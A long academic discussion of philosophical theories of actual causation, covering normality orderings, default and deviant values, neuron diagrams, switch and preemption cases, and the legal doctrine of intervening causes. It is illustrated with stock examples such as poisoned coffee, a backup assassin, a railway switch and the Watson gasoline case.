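### Whether the ranking has independent support

We can rank the colleague's possible intentions without knowing what people think of the antidote. Most people don't plan to poison anyone, and a fake poisoning is less bad than a real one. By the same standard, it is more normal for a backup assassin not to be ready. One judgment about poisoners, made in advance, therefore gives the expected verdict in both stories.

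It also gives the right result if we change the facts. Suppose the colleague really is a murderer who would have added the poison anyway, and the bodyguard adds the antidote without knowing this. I is now 2 in both the actual world and the witness without the antidote. Both worlds also contain the poison and obey the equations for P and VS, but the witness has the more typical value of A. The witness therefore passes the threshold, and the antidote is a cause of survival. The modeler has not adjusted the ranking of intentions to get this verdict.

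This variant needs the intentions variable. Without it, only A, P and VS describe each world, so the staged and real rescues have the same actual world and the same witness. No single ordering of those worlds gives the right answer for both rescues, so a modeler would have to use a different ordering for each story.

Typical and actual dependence also clearly differ in some cases. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2013) adds a variable to the story of the pens for whether the department chair forbids professors to take them. The professor ignores the policy, so whether he takes a pen does not actually depend on it. But the policy affects what is typical for him, since taking a pen breaks a rule only if the chair has made one. We can establish both facts before asking who caused the receptionist's problem. Halpern and Hitchcock use the example to argue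 against Huber's proposal to derive the equations from a normality ordering, because a single ordering could not represent both facts.

The case for the ranking is therefore good, but the verdict on the staged rescue also requires the threshold. If we only grade causes by their witnesses, the antidote is still a cause of survival, and the model contains no competing cause. This is awkward because dropping the threshold was the best way to handle the cases of the neighbor who kept her promise to water the flowers and the engineers who activated their security system every day.

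### A dam in heavy rain

A referee put a similar problem to Halpern and Hitchcock. Unusually heavy rain falls, a dam holds, and the town below is spared a flood. Let HR be 1 if there is heavy rain, DB be 1 if the dam breaks and TF be 1 if the town floods:

TF = min(HR, DB)

In the actual world, HR = 1, DB = 0 and TF = 0. The dam holding is a but-for cause of the town not flooding, and its witness is the world where the dam breaks in the same rain. If dams typically hold, this witness is less normal than the actual world, so the threshold excludes the dam holding as a cause.

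Halpern and Hitchcock suggest letting the dam's typical behavior depend on the rain, even though its actual behavior does not. This dam would have held in any weather, but they say it would not be atypical for a dam to break in such heavy rain. The professor's typical behavior depends on the chair's policy in much the same way.

For this to work, breaking must be at least as typical as holding when the rain is heavy. If breaking merely becomes less surprising, the witness is still less normal than the actual world and the dam is still not a cause. But engineers build dams to hold in heavy rain, and most dams do, so holding is typical even then by two standards that Halpern and Hitchcock accept, proper function and frequency. Their suggestion might suit a neglected dam that nobody expected to survive the storm, but the more reliable the dam, the harder it is to use the suggestion to show that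 the dam saved the town. For a well-built dam, the only apparent reason to call breaking as typical as holding is that it gives the desired verdict.

Dropping the threshold would make the dam a cause, but it would also make the antidote in the staged rescue a cause. Hitchcock's rule gives the expected verdict in both cases. By default, the dam stays intact and the town stays dry, so the network connecting DB to TF is self-contained. The dam's holding is a cause in heavy rain, when flooding depends on whether the dam breaks, but not on a dry day, when nothing depends on the dam.

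However, the rule counts too many other defaults as causes. By Hitchcock's rule, anyone who could have poisoned the victim's coffee on an ordinary day, and didn't, caused the victim to survive. As in the dam example, not poisoning the coffee and surviving are both defaults, and the victim would have died if that person had acted. The normality threshold excludes all these people as causes, because a world with a poisoning is less normal than one without.

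## Neurons at rest: defaults taken from physical systems

Hitchcock drew his default values from everyday ideas, for instance that people keep still and stay alive unless something interferes. The imaginary networks of neurons that philosophers of causation like to draw seem to leave less room for choice. A neuron in such a network stays silent unless another neuron stimulates it, so silence is its default and firing is deviant. (Real neurons sometimes fire spontaneously, but these never do.)

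### Reading a neuron diagram

David Lewis made diagrams of these networks a standard tool. Each circle is a neuron that can fire at one particular time, and the shaded ones fire. An arrow from one neuron to another means that the first, if it fires, stimulates the second. A line ending in a dot means that the first neuron, if it fires, keeps the second from firing, whatever else stimulates it. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow (2018) turns a diagram into a structural causal model by giving each neuron a variable, which is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, and writing an equation for every neuron that others affect.

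Two five-neuron diagrams matter most here. In the preemption diagram, A stimulates B, while C stimulates D and inhibits B. Either B or D is enough to make E fire. A and C both fire. The diagram can represent another story about Suzy and Billy, in which both throw rocks at a window and Suzy's rock knocks Billy's off course. C is Suzy's throw, A is Billy's throw, D is Suzy's rock hitting the window, B is Billy's rock hitting it, and E is the window shattering.

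In the short-circuit diagram, either A or C alone can make B fire. C also makes D fire, B stimulates E, and D inhibits E. Here C fires and A doesn't. In the matching story, a boulder comes loose (C) and rolls toward a hiker (B), who sees it and jumps aside (D), so it doesn't hit her (E = 0). A is a second boulder, which she would not have seen coming, but it stays where it is.

| | Preemption | Short circuit |
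| --- | --- | --- |
| B | min(A, 1 − C) | max(A, C) |
| D | C | C |
| E | max(B, D) | min(B, 1 − D) |
| Fire | A, C, D, E | B, C, D |
| Stay silent | B | A, E |

Suzy's throw caused the window to shatter. The loose boulder did not cause the hiker to escape injury, because it created the danger she escaped.

### Hall's reductions

Ned Hall pointed out in *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007) that these two models are isomorphic. Swapping 0 and 1 for A, B and E in the short circuit turns its equations and actual values into those of the preemption diagram. So the HP definition must count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's escape if it counts Suzy's throw as a cause of the shattering. We can't blame an oversimplified model of the story for this, because we can take the network itself to be the whole situation.

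The two models differ in which values are defaults. To show that E depends on C in the preemption diagram, we hold B silent, which is how a neuron behaves when left alone. In the short circuit, the corresponding step is to hold B firing after removing the only neuron that made it fire. Hall concluded that causation depends on the difference between default and deviant behavior, which structural equations omit.

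His own test uses simplified versions of the actual situation. We return one or more variables without parents to their defaults and calculate the rest from the equations. The result is a *reduction* if every variable has either its actual value or its default value. C is a cause of E if E depends on C in the actual situation, or in some reduction where C and E both still occur.

In the preemption diagram, if A stays silent, B is silent, as it actually was, and C, D and E fire as before, so this is a reduction. In this reduction, E would be silent without C, so Suzy's throw (C) is a cause. To test Billy's throw (A), we would have to silence C instead. But then B fires, which is neither its default nor what it actually did, so this is not a reduction and Billy's throw is not a cause.

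In the short circuit, C is the only neuron that fires at the start, so there is no other event to remove. The hiker's escape would depend on C if the second boulder fell, but that would add an event. The test also gives the expected verdict on the antidote in unpoisoned coffee, because no reduction can add the poison.

Hitchcock replied in 2009, defending structural equations and giving six counterexamples to Hall's test. Gallow (2023), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, cites that reply when he lists Hall's theory among those that imply causation where most people see none, as when a switch only selects a route.

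The difficulty arises with a lamp that current can reach through either a left or a right wire. An electrician repairs the right wire, and Filipa then flips a switch that sends the current left. Without her flip, the lamp would have lit through the right wire, so it seems wrong to say that she caused it to light. But in the reduction without the repair, the light depends on her flip, so Hall's test makes her flip a cause. If flipping a switch is deviant, the lamp has the same equations and defaults as the preemption diagram, with Filipa in Suzy's place and the electrician in Billy's. A theory that uses only equations and defaults must therefore treat the two cases alike. Gallow distinguishes them by denying that either position of a switch is more of a default than the other.

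### Verdicts that survive a change of variables

Gallow (2021), in *A model-invariant theory of causation*, includes the default values in the model and treats a cause as something that transmits deviant behavior to its effect. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, set out the definition. It concerns a network of one or more paths of dependence from the candidate cause to the effect. The network is causal if we can give each of its variables a contrast value so that three conditions hold:

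- The effect's contrast differs from its actual value.
- Each later variable changes from its actual value to its contrast when we change its parents in the network to their contrasts in its equation. All its other parents keep their actual values.
- If a path outside the network leaves it at one variable and rejoins it at another, both of those variables have actual values that are more deviant than their contrasts.

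The cause and the effect must also be more deviant than their contrasts, and the network must not contain a smaller causal network.

For Suzy's throw, the network is the path from C through D to E, and the contrast value of each neuron on it is 0, or silent. Setting C to 0 in D's equation silences D. Setting D to 0 in E's equation silences E, because B keeps its actual value of 0. The path through B branches off at C and rejoins at E, both of which fire, so the third condition holds. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. The corresponding path in the short circuit violates the third condition because the path through B rejoins it at E, which is silent.

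Gallow designed the theory so that removing an inessential variable, such as oxygen in a model of someone striking a match in an ordinary room, would not change its verdicts. A variable without parents is inessential if, after we replace it with its actual value, every remaining equation can still produce each value of the variable it determines. A variable with parents is inessential if it has exactly one parent and at most one child, the parent does not also affect the child directly, and the remaining equations meet the same condition after we remove it.

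The preemption diagram shows how earlier definitions violate this requirement. Since A fires, we can replace it with 1, which leaves B = 1 − C. B now has only one parent, so we can remove it too.

| Variables | Equations | HP definition | Hall's test | Gallow's 2021 theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D, E | B = min(A, 1 − C), D = C, E = max(B, D) | C is a cause | C is a cause | C is a cause |
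| B, C, D, E | B = 1 − C, D = C, E = max(B, D) | C is a cause | not a cause | C is a cause |
| C, D, E | D = C, E = max(1 − C, D) | not a cause | not a cause | C is a cause |

Hall's test fails once we remove A, because no other event remains that we could return to its default. The HP definition fails once we also remove B. In the last model, E fires whenever C is silent, whatever value we give D, so no contingency can make E depend on C. Adding a normality ordering doesn't help, since an ordering can only rule out single causes. The path from C through D to E still qualifies under Gallow's theory, because E's equation gives 0 if we set D to 0 and leave C at its actual value of 1.

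The requirement doesn't cover every variable. If we removed B and D but kept A, the equation would be E = max(A, C). This is the same equation as in the dry forest example, and the two throws play the same role in it. B is essential as long as A is in the model, because B then has two parents.

Adding a variable can also create a cause. Andreas and Günther begin with the hiker and one boulder. Halpern's normality condition correctly rules out the boulder as a cause of her escape if worlds that violate the equations are less normal, because the witness contains a rolling boulder that never came loose. Then they add a second boulder, which stays put. In the new witness, the second boulder falls instead of the first and hits the hiker. This world obeys every equation, and they judge it at least as normal as the actual one, so the first boulder becomes a cause of her escape. A modeler could avoid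 this by calling the two worlds incomparable, as Halpern and Hitchcock did for the antidote, but nothing about the boulders gives a reason to call the worlds incomparable rather than equally normal.

### Tracing a process

Gallow gave up full invariance in 2023 because of an example in which two Muppets, Fozzie and Harry, each have a switch. If the switches match, they win a million dollars, and if not, the money burns. The switches start out mismatched. Fozzie flips his to win the money, but Harry sees this and flips his too because he wants an explosion, so the money burns. If Fozzie had done nothing, Harry would have done nothing either, and the money would still have burned. The 2021 theory counts Fozzie's flip as a cause of the fire, which Gallow now thinks is wrong.

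But Gallow found a second game that reduces to the same equations and defaults. Kermit's flip activates a bomb, and Miss Piggy would have activated hers if he had not. The money burns if exactly one bomb is active. Kermit surely caused the fire, as Suzy caused the window to shatter. Yet the variable for Miss Piggy's bomb is inessential, and removing it leaves the model of Fozzie's game. Gallow considers whether we judge the two differently only because Kermit wanted the fire and Fozzie didn't. Swapping their intentions doesn't change his judgments, so he rejects the demand for invariance.

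The new theory has rules for tracing the consequences of a cause through a model. We change the cause to its contrast value and check the equations of the variables it directly affects, then continue from those that change. The main rules are:

- We trace variables in order, and any change in a variable must follow from all the changes already traced in its parents, taken together.
- If a variable's actual value is more deviant than its contrast, we must include its change whenever the other rules permit.
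- If not, we may leave the change out. Once we include it, we must trace everything that follows from it until those consequences converge on a single one.

Whatever we can reach this way is an effect. When we start with several variables, they are a joint cause only if no smaller group of them would have led to the same effect.

Suppose a tornado approaches a farm, Aunt Em runs to the storm cellar, and the tornado destroys the house. She survives if she is in the cellar or the house stands. Without the tornado, she would not have gone to the cellar and the house would have stood. Both events are deviant, so we must include both changes. Together they make no difference to her survival, so the tornado is not a cause of it. The same reasoning rules out the antidote in the staged rescue, because the colleague's poison is also a deviant consequence that we can't leave out.

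For Suzy's throw, the change in B is optional because B did not fire. We leave it out and trace the shattering through D. But this depends on having B in the model. In the model with only C, D and E, C affects E directly, so we have to change C and D together in E's equation. E still fires, so Suzy's throw is no longer a cause. Gallow accepts that removing a variable can lose a cause in this way. He keeps the weaker guarantee that inserting a variable between one parent and one child never turns a cause into a non-cause, and that adding or removing a variable without parents does not change the verdicts on the others.

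The 2023 theory also lets default states be causes and effects. Andreas and Günther object that the 2021 theory allows no causation by simple prevention, since a neuron that stays silent cannot be an effect. Under the new rules, a candidate is always a cause if the outcome depends on it, so a dam that holds in heavy rain causes the town to stay dry. Some preventions count as causation even without such dependence. If Dalton disables a museum's alarm, he causes it to stay silent even though an accomplice would otherwise have cut the power. Hitchcock's rule for self-contained networks also follows, provided that each variable has exactly one default value and that either the cause or its contrast is a default.

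The change has a drawback in the first coffee story, where nobody added poison. Survival depends on the absence of poison and the presence of the antidote together, but on neither alone. The pair is therefore a joint cause, so the antidote is part of what caused Victim to survive. Under the 2021 theory, the antidote was not part of the cause, because neither the absence of poison nor survival is deviant.

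### What makes a state the default

The defaults of neurons and moving bodies have a physical basis. A neuron left alone does not fire, and a body with no forces on it keeps its velocity. We can check both without knowing what caused any particular outcome, so the objection that defaults are chosen to fit the verdict is weak here. But Gallow wrote in 2018 that a theory using defaults is incomplete until it has an independent account of them, and he set the problem aside by working only with neurons.

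In 2023 Gallow offered some rough tests for whether a value is a default. It probably is if it is natural to describe it as a state rather than an event, or to say that nothing happened. We also expect defaults to persist when left alone. If we suppose that an event didn't occur, we tend to imagine a default in its place. When we suppose that a chef did not poison the president's meal, we imagine him cooking an ordinary one, not shooting the president. If we suppose he did not cook at all, we imagine him standing about. Gallow therefore ranks standing about as more of a default than cooking, and cooking as more of a default than poisoning.

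The last step has no physical basis. Cooking a safe meal is no closer to a resting state than cooking a poisoned one. We imagine the safe meal because chefs usually cook safe meals and ought to. This test relies on the same habit of imagination that Kahneman and Miller described and Halpern used to motivate his ranking of worlds.

The tests can also give conflicting results for physical states. We could add a variable to the tornado model for whether the house shelters Aunt Em, which it no longer does after the tornado. This lack of shelter lasts, which suggests that it is a default. But when we imagine the shelter not being lost, we readily imagine the house still standing, which suggests that the lack of shelter is a deviation. If it is a default, we can leave out the change in shelter and trace her survival through the cellar, which makes the tornado a cause of her survival, whereas if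 it is deviant, the tornado is not a cause.

Halpern's hospital example is harder still. A doctor who doesn't treat Billy does nothing about his illness, and Billy stays sick. If both are defaults, none of the doctors' omissions is a cause under the 2021 theory. Under the 2023 theory, all 100 omissions are causes, since Billy would have recovered if any one of the doctors had treated him. Andreas and Günther would amend the 2021 theory so that only causes have to be deviant. Doctor 1's omission would then be the only one that counts as a cause, provided that it is deviant and the other 99 are not. But his omission is deviant because of his duty to Billy, and physically he behaves no differently from his colleagues.

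Gallow saw part of this problem in 2018. He noted that wrongdoing and exceptional generosity depart from the moral norm in different ways, and that death might be inertial for someone who has eaten poisoned food, even though it is otherwise a departure. Andreas and Günther propose that what is deviant should depend on what we would expect if we did not know whether the cause or the effect had occurred. If one neuron is about to make E fire and another inhibits E, E's silence is deviant because we expected E to fire. This allows a preventer to transmit deviancy, as Gallow's 2021 theory was meant to require. But silence is then no longer a neuron's default in every situation, so the physical fact that a neuron rests when left alone is not enough to determine its default.

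In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald objects that the usual response to isomorphic models brings a normative element into the metaphysics of causation, which realists have reason to resist. The objection has little force against a resting neuron, because no norm requires or forbids its silence. It does apply to the hospital example when a doctor's duty determines which omission is deviant.

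## A railway switch and a backup shooter: the deviancy condition

In an example Hall devised in 2000, an engineer flips a railway switch as a train approaches, so the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin farther on, and the train reaches its destination exactly when it would have anyway. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive.

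Hitchcock's 2001 story of a trainee assassin looks similar. Trainee shoots Victim, who dies. Supervisor was standing by and would have shot Victim if Trainee had lost his nerve. But here the usual verdict is that Trainee's shot did cause the death.

| | Engineer | Trainee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C = 1 if | the engineer flips the switch | Trainee shoots |
| D = 1 if | the train takes the right-hand track | Trainee's bullet hits Victim |
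| A = 1 if | (no such variable) | Supervisor is ready to shoot |
| B = 1 if | the train takes the left-hand track | Supervisor shoots |
| E = 1 if | the train arrives | Victim dies |
| Equations | D = C, B = 1 − C, E = max(D, B) | D = C, B = min(A, 1 − C), E = max(D, B) |
| Actual values | C = D = E = 1, B = 0 | A = C = D = E = 1, B = 0 |

Trainee's equations are those of the preemption diagram, and replacing A with its actual value of 1 turns them into the engineer's equations. Conversely, we can add a variable to the engineer's model. The train can use the left-hand track only if that track is in working order, so let G be 1 if it is and 0 if not, and let B = min(G, 1 − C). This extended model has the same equations and actual values as Trainee's. Hitchcock used a fuller version in 2009 to challenge the idea that switches differ in structure from preemption.

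### Normality and the unused track

The HP definition counts the flip as a cause of the arrival even in the engineer's simple model. We hold B at 0, so that the train stays off the left-hand track, and suppose that the engineer doesn't flip the switch. The train is then on neither track and never arrives.

That witness violates the equation B = 1 − C. As Andreas and Günther explain, Halpern assumed in his 2016 book *Actual Causality* that worlds that satisfy the equations are more normal than worlds that violate them. The witness is therefore less normal than the actual world, so the flip does not count as a cause under the threshold.

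The assumption causes trouble for Trainee under Halpern's modified definition, which can hold variables only at their actual values. To make the death depend on Trainee's shot, we have to hold B at 0 while Supervisor remains ready to shoot. This violates the equation for B, so the shot alone is no longer a cause. We can still change C and A together, since a world where nobody is willing to shoot obeys every equation. But then the shot is only part of a cause, and so is Supervisor's readiness, even though Supervisor never fired. Andreas and Günther make this objection using the example of Suzy's and Billy's throws.

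The 2005 definition avoids the problem because it allows the contingency that Supervisor isn't ready. This witness satisfies the equations and contains no would-be killers, so it is at least as normal as the actual world. Trainee's shot is therefore a cause. In the extended switch, the corresponding contingency is that the left-hand track is out of order. If tracks normally work, this witness is less normal than the actual world, so the flip is not a cause.

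Halpern's model of the switch has variables for whether each track is blocked. Flipping the switch makes a difference in that model only if we suppose that the unused track is blocked, which is again abnormal. (In Nappo's train example, the other track really was blocked, so the witness required no additional blockage.) The ordering separates the two stories using a judgment anyone could make beforehand, that tracks usually work and people aren't usually ready to kill.

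### Leaving facts open

Andreas and Günther reach the same verdicts without supposing anything contrary to fact. In their 2025 article *Factual Difference-Making*, they first set aside some of the facts, leaving open whether the cause and the effect occur. They then add the cause and check whether the effect follows.

Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, sets out the definition. A model consists of a set M of equations for two-valued variables and a set V of facts, each giving the actual value of one variable. Suppose that C and E both occur. Then C is a cause of E if we can choose some of the facts, V′, and some of the equations, M′, that meet five conditions:

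1. V′ and M′ leave open both whether C occurs and whether E occurs.
2. V′ is as large as possible, so that adding any other fact from V would settle C or E.
3. If we intervene to give C and the variables in V′ their actual values, the equations in M′ guarantee E, whatever the values of the other variables.
4. M′ includes the equation of every descendant of C, meaning every variable that depends on C directly or through other variables.
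5. Consider each fact outside V′ whose variable is neither a descendant nor an ancestor of C. That fact must be more deviant than its negation.

The second condition keeps us from ignoring facts unnecessarily. The third uses interventions so that we reason only from causes to effects. Otherwise, if Supervisor didn't shoot, we could infer that Trainee must have.

The freedom to drop equations helps when one cause depends on another. Suppose that E needs both A and C, and that A produces C. As long as we keep the equation C = A, we can't keep A without settling C. Dropping the equation lets us keep A and test C separately. But without the fourth condition, we could drop any equation, and the boulder that rolls toward the hiker would become a cause of her escape, because we could ignore the fact that it created the danger by coming loose.

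The fifth condition, deviancy, allows us to leave an independent fact open only if that fact is more deviant than its negation.

To test whether Trainee's shot caused Victim's death, we keep the fact that Supervisor didn't shoot (B = 0). We can't also keep the fact that she was ready, because the two facts together imply that Trainee shot. So we leave her readiness open. With B = 0, if we add Trainee's shot, his bullet hits Victim and Victim dies. Being ready to murder someone violates a moral norm, so the deviancy condition holds and the shot is a cause.

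In the engineer's simple model, every equation belongs to a descendant of C, so we have to keep them all. Together they imply that the train arrives whether or not she flips the switch. We can't leave the arrival open even if we set aside every fact, so the flip fails the first condition. The extended switch meets the first condition but fails the fifth.

| Candidate cause | Facts we keep | Independent fact we leave open | Is that fact deviant? | Cause? |
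| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lightning in the dry forest | none | someone dropped a match | yes | yes |
| Trainee's shot | Supervisor didn't shoot | Supervisor was ready | yes | yes |
| the flip, in the extended model | the train wasn't on the left-hand track | that track was in working order | no | no |
| the antidote in unpoisoned coffee | none | nobody added poison | no | no |

Trainee's shot counts as a cause only if the model includes A. If we replace A with 1, the equations guarantee that Victim dies, just as they guarantee that the train arrives, so the shot is no longer a cause. Likewise, in the example with a backup assassin who would have poisoned a drink, the first assassin's poisoning is not a cause of the death in the three-variable model. It becomes one only if we add the variable for whether the backup was ready.

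### Which facts are deviant

*A Regularity Theory of Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2024) treats an event as more deviant than its absence unless the absence violates a norm that is active in the situation. A neighbor who promised to water a plant and didn't is therefore a cause of its death, but Vladimir Putin, who also didn't water it, is not, because he had made no promise.

They leave open what norms are and when they are active. Their verdict that the antidote in unpoisoned coffee is not a cause depends on the absence of poison not being deviant. If an assassin's habits could make poisoning the norm, the antidote would be a cause, as it was under the normality ordering. They also admit that events and absences can be hard to tell apart. A plant's death could be an event or the absence of continued life, and they suspect that which it is depends on norms.

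The 2024 condition also requires the candidate cause to be more deviant than its negation, which is how the theory excludes Putin. The 2025 wording has the same effect if we read it literally, since no variable is its own ancestor or descendant. However, Beckers applies it only to other variables when he tests Trainee's shot.

This requirement undercuts an objection that Andreas and Günther raise against Gallow's 2021 theory. Under that theory, a switch position that is as deviant as the alternative can't cause anything, not even the train's taking one track instead of the other. Andreas and Günther call this hard to accept, but their own 2024 condition implies it too. The same problem arises in the election that a candidate won by six votes to five. If voting for her is no more deviant than voting for her rival, none of the six votes caused her victory. A modeler could reply that a vote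 for her is an event and its absence is not, but we could equally describe that absence as a vote for her rival. Halpern allowed ties in his ordering to avoid this result.

### Three theories in one

Andreas and Günther contrast factual difference-making with counterfactual theories and with regularity theories. In a regularity theory, a cause belongs to a minimal set of actual conditions that, given the laws, is sufficient for the effect. Beckers proves that the 2025 definition is equivalent to a counterfactual theory and to a regularity theory.

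The regularity theory, from 2024, requires only that V′ and M′ not imply E, while the 2025 definition requires them to leave both C and E open. The two definitions are equivalent. C and E both occurred, and the actual facts obey the equations, so no selection of facts and equations can imply that either failed to occur. By the third condition, adding C to V′ and M′ implies E. If V′ and M′ implied C, they would therefore imply E too, so leaving E open is enough to leave C open. Brad Weslake remarked in a 2025 commentary on the article that the two definitions contain the "identical formal theory."

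The proof assumes that both definitions have the same deviancy condition, but the one printed in 2024 is different. It covers only the candidate cause and facts whose variables have no equation. Suppose we add a maintenance crew to the extended switch, with K = 1 if the crew looks after the left-hand track and G = K. We can keep K, drop the equation G = K and leave G open. The 2024 condition doesn't apply to G, because G has an equation, so the flip becomes a cause of the arrival. The 2025 condition does apply to G and rules out the flip. The 2025 definition is therefore an improvement, even though the rest of the theory is the same.

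For the counterfactual version, Beckers replaces "V′ and M′ leave E open" with "E doesn't follow from V′ and M′ when we set C to 0." The third condition guarantees E when C is 1, so if E also followed when C is 0, V′ and M′ would already settle it. Beckers accepts that two definitions can agree about every case and still differ in what they treat as basic. But Andreas and Günther argued for factual difference-making by pointing to its verdicts, and the counterfactual version gives the same ones.

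Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, proves a similar result that makes the role of deviancy easier to see. In his version, we look for a world that obeys M′, where neither C nor E occurs, and that keeps as many actual facts as possible. For Trainee, this is the world where Supervisor isn't ready and nobody shoots, which the 2005 HP definition also uses as its witness. The deviancy condition now requires each independent variable that changes to move from a more deviant value to a less deviant one. This is much like Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline for comparing a witness with the actual world variable by variable, but the deviancy condition does not allow ties.

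This version still tests whether C guarantees E while some variables have no value. Ackermans also offers a fully counterfactual theory, which starts from the imagined world, sets C back to 1 and checks whether E occurs. The two theories can give different results when the equations are complicated. Suppose that E occurs if C = 1 and A and B match, or if C = 0 and at least one of A and B is 1. In the actual world, all four variables are 1. In the only world where C and E are both 0, A and B are also 0. If we set C back to 1 in that world, A and B match, so E occurs and C is a cause. Under factual difference-making, we keep either A or B and leave the other open. C then doesn't guarantee that A and B match, so it is not a cause.

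Ackermans has no clear intuition about this case, and his theory agrees with Andreas and Günther's on every case they discuss. He prefers his own partly because people are used to imagining that an event didn't happen, but find it hard to imagine an event that neither happens nor fails to happen. His theories and Beckers's counterfactual version all keep the deviancy condition, so the proofs do not show whether causation should depend on norms.

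### The surgeon

Beckers tests that condition by continuing the shooting story. Victim is still barely alive and arrives at a hospital, where a trainee surgeon on her first residency removes the bullet and saves Victim's life. Her supervisor is standing by and would have operated if she had lost her nerve.

The equations are the same as for the shooting, with operations in place of shots and survival in place of death. It seems just as clear that the trainee surgeon caused Victim to survive. But her supervisor was supposed to be ready, so his readiness is not more deviant than its negation. We therefore can't leave his readiness open, and the definition implies that her operation was not a cause of Victim's survival.

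If the deviancy condition also applies to the candidate cause, the operation does not qualify as a cause for another reason. The trainee had a duty to operate, so operating was not deviant. The same problem arises with the neighbor who kept her promise to water the flowers, and it would arise here even without a supervisor.

We can separate the two problems by supposing that the trainee was off duty and volunteered. Her operation is then more deviant than doing nothing, but it still isn't a cause because the supervisor was on duty. If he had also been off duty and had only offered to help if needed, his readiness would be deviant and her operation would be a cause. It seems implausible that whether she saved Victim depends on whether her supervisor was on duty.

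Halpern's threshold has the same difficulty. To make Victim's survival depend on the operation, we have to suppose that the supervisor wasn't ready, or was ready but did nothing. Both are less normal than what happened. If we drop the threshold and only grade causes, the operation is a cause, but so is flipping the switch.

### From structure to deviancy

Beckers also argues that Andreas and Günther have changed their explanation of why the switch differs from preemption. He counts seven definitions in their papers since 2020. In their early papers, they mostly distinguished the two cases by structure alone and criticized other theories for failing to do so. In their two 2024 papers, they needed the deviancy condition to get the right verdict on the extended switch and on Halpern's model with blocked tracks.

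The contrast is clearest with Andreas and Günther (2022), who wrote that causal models lacked a distinction between events and absences, "not default considerations". They handled all the switches by structure alone. In the simple model, they ruled out the flip as a cause because the equations guarantee that the train arrives whichever facts we set aside, the same reason as in 2025. For more realistic models, they added a rule, based on a principle of Carolina Sartorio's, that a cause and its absence must not both be able to bring about the effect. They argued that a realistic model should treat the tracks alike, with a variable, H, for whatever the right-hand track needs. The equations become D = min(C, H) and B = min(G, 1 − C). Flipping the switch guarantees that the train arrives if we know only that H = 1, and not flipping it guarantees the arrival if we know only that G = 1. The flip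 therefore breaks the rule and is not a cause.

But the rule fails if we add a similar variable to the shooting. Let H be 1 if Trainee's gun works, so that D = min(C, H). If we know only that Supervisor is ready, we can't tell whether Victim dies, because Trainee might fire a faulty gun. If we also suppose that Trainee doesn't shoot, Victim must die, because Supervisor shoots instead. So Trainee's shot also violates the rule and no longer counts as a cause. The two models now have the same equations and actual values, so no purely structural rule can distinguish between them.

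Andreas and Günther therefore had good reason to look beyond structure. The change was also less abrupt than Beckers suggests. They had already called for a distinction between events and absences in 2022, and their 2024 account of deviancy starts from that distinction and adds norms to deal with omissions.

Beckers's dilemma is a stronger objection than Andreas and Günther's change of mind. If structure explains the difference, then by their own standard their later definitions give the wrong verdict on some versions of the switch. If deviancy explains it, those definitions fail whenever the backup is not deviant, as with the surgeon. The argument about the faulty gun rules out the first option, so their definitions still fail in the surgeon case. Beckers adds that they can hardly use intuitions about these cases as fixed data after revising their own view of what the intuitions show.

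In a July 2025 talk in Munich, *Refined Deviancy for Factual Difference-Making*, Günther (2025) proposed revising the condition by distinguishing an inferential notion of deviancy from a weak one. To answer Beckers, a revised condition would have to let us leave open whether the supervising surgeon is ready but not whether the unused track works, although both are as they should be.

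## Spilled gasoline and a burning ship: orderings taken from the law

In most of the earlier examples, the modeler had to judge which worlds are more normal. Courts already rank wrongdoing by how serious it is, and Halpern and Hitchcock use that ranking in one example. Anne negligently spills gasoline, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire starts. Under the law, Anne's negligence is a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he threw the cigarette maliciously.

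### Intervening causes

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of this doctrine in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, by Michael Moore, sets it out in three steps. First, a cause must be a necessary condition of the harm, or at least a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for it. Second, only free, informed, voluntary human actions and abnormal coincidences of natural events can be causes, while all other conditions are background. Third, such an action or coincidence is a cause only if no other such action or coincidence comes between it and the harm. One that does come between them is an intervening cause, which lawyers say breaks the causal chain.

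According to Moore, a later person's action breaks the causal chain only if that person acts voluntarily and without coercion, and the defendant did not supply the motive. The later person must also be seriously at fault, which usually means intending the harm and sometimes means being reckless about it, but never means mere negligence.

Halpern and Hitchcock based their example on *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & R.R. Co.* (1910), a case decided by the Court of Appeals of Kentucky. One evening in June 1907, a tank car derailed in Louisville and its gasoline ran down the street. About four hours later, Charles Duerr struck a match a block away. The explosion threw John Watson from his bed and fractured his jaw. He sued the railroad company, and several witnesses described its track as rotten.

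Duerr testified that he had been lighting a cigar and knew nothing about the gasoline. But another witness saw no cigar, the company had fired Duerr that morning, and two men said they had heard him propose setting the car on fire. The trial judge concluded that Duerr had acted maliciously and ordered the jury to find for the company. The Court of Appeals sent the case back because his motive was a question for the jury. The company could be liable if he was careless, since someone was likely to light a match near so much vapor, but not if he was malicious, because it could not have foreseen such an act.

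The court also reasoned that a match used carelessly could not have caused the explosion without the gasoline. The same is true of a match used maliciously, so only the argument about foresight distinguishes the two versions.

### Anne's negligence and Bob's malice

Halpern and Hitchcock use six variables. AN is 1 if Anne is negligent, AS if she spills the gasoline, BC if Bob is careless (he doesn't notice the gasoline), BM if he is malicious, BT if he throws the cigarette, and F if there is a fire. The equations are:

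AS = AN
BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS)
F = min(AS, BT)

Under the second equation, Bob throws his cigarette even if there is no gasoline on the ground. In both versions of the story, Anne's negligence and Bob's fault are but-for causes of the fire.

| | AN | AS | BC | BM | BT | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Bob is careless:** actual world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
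| witness for Bob's carelessness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob is malicious:** actual world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| witness for Bob's malice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

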